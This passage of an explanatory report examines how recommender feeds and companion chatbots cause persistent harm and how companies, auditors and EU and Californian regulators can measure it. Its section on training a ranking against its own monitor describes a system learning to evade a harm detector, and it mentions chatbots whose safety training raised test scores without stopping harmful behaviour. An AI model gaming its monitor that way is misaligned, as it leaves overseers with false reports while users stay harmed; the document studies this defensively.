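| Cutting the scores of borderline videos | Real: Facebook | About 74,000 people, half with the change | Exposure and interactions |
| Prompts to take a break | Real: four short-video services | 104 people | Time until people stopped, and their ratings |
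| Moving harmful videos down or replacing them | Real: YouTube | 18,000 automated accounts | Share of recommendations labelled harmful |
| Ranking that allows for changing tastes | Simulated | Simulated, using film data | Clicks and harmful choices |
| Breaks timed by an algorithm | Simulated | Simulated, using real datasets | Long-run use |
| Paired recommenders | Simulated | Simulated | Balanced or addiction-like behaviour |

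*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) tested two filters for YouTube recommendations, both of which could run on a user's own device. Downranking moves videos that a classifier labels as harmful to the bottom of the list, and replacement swaps them for random harmless ones. Each sock-puppet account first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. Then, in each of 30 rounds, it received recommendations and watched one, usually from near the top. Some accounts used the homepage and others the "Up Next" list.

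The team measured what YouTube recommended before the filter altered the list, to see whether YouTube itself had learned to recommend less harmful material. By the last round, harmful videos made up 4.70% of recommendations without a filter and 4.16% with one. Most of the benefit was on the homepage, where the share of harmful videos changed as follows over the 30 rounds:

| Harmful share of starting history | No filter | Downranking |
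|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |
| A quarter | +0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Half | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |

Downranking beat replacement by about one percentage point in each case, although replacement hides every video that the classifier labels harmful. The researchers suspect that random substitutes made the viewing history erratic, which gave YouTube less to learn from.

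The effect is modest, and neither filter had a significant effect on physical, sexual or hateful content separately. The same classifier ran the filters and scored the results, using only titles and descriptions. A harmful video with an innocent title would stay near the top of the list and not be counted as harmful. The classifier was wrong about roughly 6% of its test videos, which is more than the share of harmful videos it was measuring here. However, these figures leave out the benefit to a real user of not seeing the videos that the filter hid.

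**Allowing for changing tastes.** A company might simply add a penalty for harm to the ranking formula. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how this can fail. In their model, the service never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find them elsewhere:

chance of harm = chance of rejecting the recommendations × harmful share of what the user then chooses

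If users' tastes are fixed, the most clickable recommendations are also the safest, because they keep the user from looking elsewhere. The company then maximises clicks as before, despite the penalty. Suppose a user rejects 20% of recommendations, and 5% of what she finds elsewhere is harmful, so the chance of harm is 1%. A more clickable feed that she rejects 10% of the time would halve that chance to 0.5%. But if that feed also shifts her tastes, so that 20% of what she finds elsewhere is harmful, the chance of harm rises to 2%.

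Chee and colleagues designed a ranking method that accounts for shifts in people's tastes. They tested it on film data, using parental guidance ratings to decide which films counted as harmful. The method did up to 77% better than simpler methods at combining clicks with low harm. This result depends on their assumption that people's tastes move towards whatever they choose, and they did not test the method on real users.

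**Timing breaks.** Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use feeds on interest, much as foxes feed on rabbits, and too much use exhausts it:

rate of change of λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

rate of change of z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user asks for content, z is the user's interest (from 0 to 1), and p is the share of requests that the service answers by suggesting a break. The habit fades at rate α, and good recommendations strengthen it at rate β. Interest recovers at rate γ, and use depletes it at rate δ.

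With α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ = δ, use settles at 0.75 requests per unit of time without breaks. If the service answers half the requests with a break, use settles at 1. The user makes more requests but gets content for only half of them, so the amount of content shown falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A company that counts visits would welcome this change, but one that sells advertisements between videos might not.

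Saig and Rosenfeld set out to maximise long-term use, and their simulations measured only that. In these equations, breaks increase use only if β is more than twice α. If β is lower, a service with this aim would never suggest a break, even to an exhausted user.

Break prompts need trials on real people, and two such trials offer lessons about design. Meinhardt and colleagues found that ratings of a pop-up dropped after about a minute if people ignored it, while ratings of slowly spreading dots held up for more than two and a half minutes. *Time2Stop* (2024), an eight-week trial of prompts against smartphone overuse, randomly varied the type of prompt each person received over time. This design gives many comparisons per person and works well for measuring immediate reactions, but it is less suited to persistent harm because last week's prompts may still be affecting this week's sleep.

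**Pairing recommenders.** *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender with two parts. One receives a reward whenever the user accepts a recommendation. The other receives a reward when the user stays away from content and a penalty when use is prolonged. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

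When the recommender optimised only for engagement, simulated users who found most content highly addictive generally developed addiction-like behaviour. Adding the second part reduced this, but many users eventually left the service. When every interaction updated both parts, more users settled into short sessions alternating with healthy activities. Livella and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size. The simulation also assumes that long sessions do harm and that users respond in fixed ways, so the design is promising but untested outside simulation.

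### Training the system on its own monitor

If a company with a working detector trains the ranking to reduce the number of flags, the ranking could do so either by helping users or by making harm to them harder to detect.

The app's rule, for example, counts nights cut short and overridden time limits. A ranking trained against that rule might learn to keep people watching from six in the evening until just before midnight, so that they lose their evenings instead of their sleep. Product teams can cause the same failure without machine learning by making the time-limit setting harder to find. Fewer people will then set limits, so fewer will override them.

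Suppose the app still has 10,000 harmed users, but the new ranking changes their behaviour so that the detector catches 40% of them instead of 80%. Total flags fall from 57,500 to 53,500. If the company still assumes 80% sensitivity when it estimates the number of harmed users from the flags, its estimate falls from 10,000 to about 4,700. It will report that it has halved the harm, although nobody is better off. Williams and colleagues found something similar in chatbots, where extra safety training could improve test scores while doing little to stop the harmful behaviour.

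Choosing which changes to launch can have the same effect as training. If a company tests 200 changes that do nothing and keeps those that show a statistically significant drop in flags, it will keep about five by chance. It will also keep any changes that reduce flags only by hiding harm.

The main safeguard is an outcome measure that neither the ranking nor the people who tune it can use. The random survey that checks the detector could be this measure, if a separate team runs it and keeps the individual answers out of every training set. The company should use the measure to check major decisions, not to choose among hundreds of small variants, or it will become another target. After each major change, the team should check whether the detector is missing more harmed people than before.

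The company should also repeat the exit test after every change to the ranking weights, the model's design or the controls. A "not interested" button that worked with last month's ranking may fail with this month's, because the new model may give more weight to lingering. Routine retraining can also alter the result, so the company should run the test every three months even if engineers have changed nothing else. If a control that used to remove 90% of the excess now removes 60%, it has fallen below the 80% pass mark, and the company should reverse the change or repair the control, even if flags have fallen.

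### What a safer feed costs the company

Some improvements barely reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't always produce the most use. But the alternative rankings also left well-being unchanged, so we can't tell from them how much a ranking that improved well-being would reduce active time.

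Moehring and colleagues argue that a change that looks like a failure at first can succeed later, because satisfied users stay longer. Suppose 95% of users stay from one month to the next, and a safer feed cuts viewing by 2% per user but raises monthly retention to 95.2%. Among the original users, total monthly viewing exceeds what it would have been under the old feed after about ten months. The company needs a little over two years to recover all the viewing it lost. A 12-month holdout would be just long enough to show the crossover, but a team judged on quarterly figures would have abandoned the change long before then.

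The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the tests on a Chinese video service, people came back slightly more often and mostly watched less, but each test lasted only a week. Nobody has published a test in which a less harmful feed lost viewing at first and later regained it.

The argument is also weakest for the users in the most trouble. A user who cuts down from three hours a day to one must keep using the app for three times as long to provide the same total viewing. That could happen if she would otherwise have burned out and deleted the app. But someone who has come back every night for years, despite wanting to stop, was not about to leave, so helping her does little to retain her. To help her, the company has to accept the lost viewing, either for her sake or because a law requires it to reduce the risk.

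## Checking a service from outside the company

A legal duty to reduce harm achieves little unless someone outside the company can check whether the harm has fallen. Outsiders rarely have the weekly records, surveys and experiments they would need to be sure. They can instead run sock-puppet accounts, ask users to donate their data, apply for data under European law, and read the company's risk assessments or internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

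A persistent harm pattern requires harm, repetition and the lack of a viable exit. None of these sources reliably establishes all three:

| Source | Harm | Repetition | No viable exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | No | Repeated exposure of an account, not of a person | Yes for controls over the feed, hardly at all for stopping or leaving |
| Donated data | Yes, if donors also answer questions | Yes, for the donors | Partly, from failed attempts in the records |
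| Researcher access to company data | Only if someone has asked users | Yes, for users in general | Yes, if the company logs its controls or tests them |
| Company risk assessments | The company's own judgement | Rarely | Rarely |
| Court documents | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A sock-puppet account, which researchers run to imitate a user, can record a month of sad videos but can't show how they would affect a person's mood. Such accounts are more useful for testing whether users can stop these recommendations, because researchers can make matching accounts behave differently and compare what each receives. The 2026 audits of TikTok's controls used this method.

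### Data from real users

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people request the records a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers. A timestamped viewing history can reveal short nights of sleep and recurring topics over many weeks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes donated histories as the most natural record of how people behave, but notes that researchers can't use them for controlled tests of particular scenarios.

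Donors are also volunteers, so they may not be typical users. If they are typical and 1% of users are in a harmful state, 1,000 donors will include about ten harmed people. Researchers can find more by advertising for people who have trouble stopping, but then they can't estimate how common such people are.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers two other ways to get data. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply for internal data, and a national regulator vets them and their project. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

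A company's internal data could show how long users stay in a harmful state and how often a control works. But a right of access only helps if the company has collected the relevant data. If it has never asked users about their sleep, for example, researchers would need to survey users themselves and, with the users' consent, link the answers to the company's records. Without a duty to measure, access rules may even give companies a reason not to ask.

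Regulators and platforms have also clashed over access. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The decision ended the Commission's case against X, although X could still challenge it in court.

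Documents from lawsuits can contain information that outsiders could not measure. The public learned from them about Instagram's survey of bad experiences and the 1.4% fall in use from TikTok's 60-minute prompt. However, lawyers choose documents that help their side, and many of the documents are years old by the time the public reads them. They are good evidence of what a company knew on a certain date, but weaker evidence of how its service works now.

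### Learning how to steer a feed

Most sock-puppet accounts follow a script, such as watching every dieting video to the end. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) presents software that works out its own script by trial and error. An auditor chooses a topic and a mood, such as sad videos about mental health, and the software learns which actions fill the feed with matching videos.

1. A model reads a video's description and a transcript of its sound. It scores the video from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the topic, and from 0 to 1 for how negative it is.
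2. The software skips, watches, likes, bookmarks or reposts the video.
3. TikTok shows the next video, and the model scores that one too.
4. The software receives a reward that depends on how close the new video is to the target.
5. It uses the reward to revise its estimate of how useful that action was.

The reward is:

reward = 1 − distance to the target ÷ √2

The target is a score of 1 for both topic and negativity, and the greatest possible distance from it is √2. A cheerful cat video that scores 0.1 for both earns a reward of 0.1, while a video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for negativity earns 0.68.

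The software then updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next video − old estimate)

α determines how fast the software learns, and γ how much it values later rewards. Suppose its estimate for liking a mildly sad video is 2, the reward is 0.68, and its best estimate for the next video is 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 2.14. Because of the γ term, the software can learn that an action is useful even if it pays off only several videos later.

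This learning takes thousands of videos for each topic. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stops accounts that seem automated or overused. Le and colleagues therefore replaced the learning on TikTok with a fixed rule of liking matching videos and skipping the rest. Each account went through at least 100 videos, continued until it had liked four of the last ten, and then skipped another 50. The tests show that simple liking can steer TikTok's recommendations, but not that the software can learn a better way to do this.

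On TikTok, an account that liked pet videos got about three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled, and one that liked sports videos got twice as many. An account that liked sad videos about mental health had got twice as many of them as the control after 125 videos, and three times as many by the end, even though it skipped everything in the final stretch. An account that liked sad videos on any subject got no more of them than the control, which suggests that the system responds to topics more than moods.

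These figures are rough. Each experiment used one account, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In a hand-labelled sample, the model also misclassified about a quarter of the videos on other topics as mental health videos. Such errors occur in both accounts' feeds and tend to make the feeds look more alike, so the steering may have been stronger than it appears.

### From a possible feed to the number of people in it

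Showing that a feed can be steered to a topic doesn't show how many users end up with such a feed. Suppose auditors of the invented video app find that accounts that like every dieting video and skip everything else get a feed full of dieting videos in 18 of 20 runs. The audit would give the same result whether 0.1% or 5% of the app's million users behave like that, but about 900 people would have such a feed in the first case and about 45,000 in the second.

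Some of those people will also be content with what they see. A dietitian might like dieting videos all day and come to no harm. To judge whether steering harms users, outsiders need to know how many real users behave like the test account and how those users are doing. Donated histories can help with the first question and surveys with the second.

AutoLike would be more useful for finding ways out of a harmful feed if an auditor reversed its target. The software could start from an account whose feed was full of self-harm videos and look for the shortest series of actions that cleared them. Le and colleagues suggest a use of this kind, in which a regulator checks whether skipping videos is enough to avoid harmful content. If software trained on thousands of videos couldn't clear the feed, ordinary users would have little chance. The regulator would still need to observe people even if the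 software succeeded, because they might not find the same actions.

### Repeating old audits

A regulator that orders a company to change its feed will want to repeat the original test afterwards. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok responds to users, mainly one by Boeker and Urman from about three and a half years before and a later one by Vombatkere and colleagues. The attempt took roughly nine person-months.

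The earlier studies were hard to repeat partly because one team had published incomplete code and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The written descriptions also left out details such as how long to watch certain videos. TikTok had changed as well. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the videos, and the structure of its web pages changed several times during the repeat. TikTok banned five of the test accounts before the audit ended and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up there.

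In each scenario, two accounts went through 250 videos on each of four days. One account watched, liked or followed in a particular way, and the other served as a control.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behave identically | 35% | 10% |
| Action with the most influence | Following a creator | Watching |
| Effect of watching beyond 75% of a video | Little | Strong at four times the video's length |
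| Share of videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last result clearly held. The methods may explain some of the change, so it does not necessarily show that TikTok had made watching more important. In some earlier tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

TikTok may have ignored most of the likes and follows in the 2025 test, in which case the test couldn't measure their influence. The team requested its accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR and found that the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the phone app appeared normally.

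The choice of measure also mattered, since a researcher could honestly report either a huge or a modest effect of location. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by the share of hashtags their videos had in common, accounts in the United States were 25–38% similar to one another and most foreign accounts were far less similar. When any shared hashtag counted as a match, the figures were 80–90% within the United States and about 65% for most comparisons across countries.

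When the team repeated some scenarios within a short period, the results agreed. An audit can evidently be reliable when it is done and wrong a few years later, so its date is as important as its result. Auditors should fix their measure in advance, keep a copy of every video's details, and check the service's own record of what each account did. A regulator checking whether an order worked should also run the same test continuously from before the order until well after it, because one test before and one after can't distinguish the order's effect from that of other changes.

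### How the Commission's cases work

The most ambitious outside checks so far are the European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the risks their design creates, including risks to mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. A company can breach Article 34 by failing to examine a risk properly, even if nobody has proved how many people its platform harmed.

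Preliminary findings, which news reports often call charges, set out the European Commission's case against a company. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A case can also end in binding commitments, as an earlier one about TikTok's advertising did.

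By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision on TikTok's addictive design, Facebook and Instagram's addictive design, or TikTok's rabbit holes.

### TikTok's addictive design

The February 2026 case is about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which make it hard to stop using TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users. It also alleges that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, both of which the company can easily measure.

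The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards too weak because users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

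The criticism of the assessment is convincing if TikTok left out night-time use, because that is among the most obvious things to check. Outsiders can't yet judge the rest of the criticism. In March, Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted that the Commission had published only a summary of its findings. An EU spokesperson had claimed that TikTok was by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. This could be because TikTok is popular with teenagers at every hour, so a better comparison would be the share of each platform's teenage use that falls after midnight.

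### Facebook and Instagram

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the same four kinds of feature as the TikTok case. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's, and wants the company to dismantle the features.

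The largest deactivation experiment covered Facebook and Instagram and found only small average benefits from leaving. This gives Meta better evidence than TikTok has, but it is a weak defence against the allegation because the experiment included no children and tested leaving a whole platform rather than removing infinite scroll from Instagram's feed. Meta could answer the allegation directly by running a trial of that change.

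The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

### The rabbit-hole case against TikTok

On 6 November the Commission alleged that TikTok had failed to assess properly how recommendations in its "For You" feed lead people into long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission had previously focused on features that keep people watching.

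*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even if every video follows its rules. But TikTok grouped this risk with others, including long hours of use and dangerous challenges, and gave them all a single set of ratings. It rated the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings don't show how common rabbit holes are or whether the safeguards shorten them.

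TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that TikTok's main safeguard against repetition deals with videos that break no rules, so the removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, but the important figure is how many got a better feed.

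TikTok calls its main safeguard "dispersion". It is supposed to break up runs of similar videos, but the company did not disclose how much repetition it allows. A user's exposure depends on both the limit and the period it covers. If a rule allows one video in five to be about body image, someone who watches 300 videos in a night can still see 60 on that topic.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports the Commission's view that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission says the button stops working because TikTok's system gives viewing time priority over the user's request to see less. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find and use,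 and test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

The Commission is right to look for a conflict between the button and viewing time, because people often linger on things they have decided to avoid. But if TikTok ignored viewing time altogether, users who never find the button could lose a partly effective way to see less of a topic. In the 2026 audits, accounts saw less of a topic after skipping it, probably because TikTok took into account how briefly they watched. TikTok could instead keep counting quick skips and ignore long viewing on sensitive topics, or at least on topics the user has rejected. A randomised trial could compare these versions.

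### Why the case is about permitted videos

Commission officials told Martin that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including videos from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One official called this the "least harmful" category of content.

The choice to follow permitted videos makes sense because the case is about the recommender. If the investigators had followed a chain of banned videos, TikTok could have answered that it needed to remove them faster. Removing permitted videos would deprive people who enjoy them, and a meal diary may do no harm to someone who sees one a week. The Commission objects to TikTok showing hundreds of them in succession to someone who is becoming preoccupied with her weight, which TikTok can stop doing without taking any video down.

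This approach also avoids some of the argument about censorship, but TikTok would still have to decide which topics are sensitive. A limit on "sadness" could hide videos from people who find comfort in them, such as someone grieving for a parent who wants to watch other people talk about grief every evening for a month. If a limit on repetition applies by default, users should be able to lift it, and TikTok should check later whether those who did so are all right.

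The case is also harder to prove than one about banned material, because investigators can't point to a single shocking video and have to show that the sequence does harm. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. That would be roughly 200 videos for each of 100 accounts, which is enough to test repetition and the controls carefully. Expert opinion about a sequence of videos is weaker evidence of harm than measurements of the people who watched it.

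The Commission also obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, which may contain such measurements. It is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. A company that recognised the test accounts could, for example, give them a better feed. TikTok can inspect the evidence, but independent researchers can't repeat the tests. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving its code to a few outside experts now and publishing its methods once it has stopped using them.

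TikTok's own testing may provide better evidence. Martin recalls the case of Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. TikTok had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users, which included him. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, it could compare exposure, night-time use and reports of distress with and without the safeguard, for millions of people. TikTok should never have withheld this kind of protection from a control group, but since it did, regulators should ask for the results.

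The Commission says the case inspired a provision in its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September. The provision would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" weakens the provision, because a company could comply by adding one survey question and giving the answers a tiny weight.

### What companion chatbots must report

Outsiders know even less about chatbots, because conversations are private and two users who type the same words can get different replies. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those that only handle tasks such as customer service.

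As enacted in October 2025, the law requires an operator to:

- make clear that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI
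- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. It must not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

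These are sensible minimum duties, but the reports will show little about persistent harm. An operator that made 12,000 referrals might have referred 12,000 people once each, or the same 1,000 people every month. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress. Without the number of users, nobody can compare a small service with a large one. The law also requires no figures on dependence, false beliefs or attempts to cut down on use. California could fix part of this by requiring the number of different people referred and the share of them referred again within four weeks.

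Many late-night sessions will end before the three-hour reminder is due. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion from 11.40 pm until 2 am stops 40 minutes before the first one. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users at risk and a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. It applies the reminders to adults as well, but doesn't require annual figures.

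European rules may eventually require more. Bot Mutiny reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Like very large platforms, such services must assess and reduce risks and give researchers access to data. The effect of these duties will depend largely on how far they cover conversations unrelated to web search.

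### What a reviewer should ask a company to produce

A reviewer with legal powers should ask for the underlying tables as well as summaries, and for the date of every figure. If the company doesn't have an item, it should have to explain why and say when it will have it.

1. **The definition of harm.** Ask for the written rule for entering and leaving a harmful state, with the number of users who meet it each week. The company should repeat the count under a stricter and a looser rule.
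2. **How long people stay.** Of the users in a harmful state in a given week, how many were still in it one, four and twelve weeks later, and how many recovered but came back? The company should count people who deleted the app separately.
3. **Answers from users.** Ask for the exact questions, response rates and results of a random survey on sleep, distress and failed attempts to stop. It should include people the company's detector never flagged and people who have left.
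4. **Alarm thresholds.** The company should supply the threshold for each response, the share of users flagged, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each age group. Ask who can change the threshold and whether that person also has a target for engagement.
5. **Limits on repetition.** Ask how many similar items a user can see, over what period, before a safeguard acts. The company should also report how many users exceeded the limit anyway.
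6. **Tests of every control.** For each button, time limit and reset, ask how much unwanted content or use remained after one week and after four. Figures on adoption are no substitute. Ask also how many ordinary users could find the control without help.
7. **Attempts to leave.** How many people began to delete an account or cancel a subscription, how many finished, and how many returned within a month? Ask why they returned.
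8. **Experiments, including abandoned ones.** Request a full list of tests that measured well-being, night-time use or the effect of a safeguard, with results for the heaviest users as well as the average. A complete list makes it harder to publish only the flattering results.
9. **A history of changes.** The company should list the signals its ranking uses, their weights and the date of each change, so that the reviewer can compare them with changes in the number of harmed users.
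10. **Access for test accounts.** The company should agree not to ban the reviewer's declared accounts and should supply its record of what they did. The reviewer should run some undeclared accounts as well, and investigate if the declared ones get a noticeably better feed.
11. **For chatbots, figures on people as well as conversations.** Ask how many different users the company flagged for distress, false beliefs or dependence, and what share it flagged again in later weeks. The company should also produce tests of how its chatbot responds to a goodbye and to a user who says they want to use it less.
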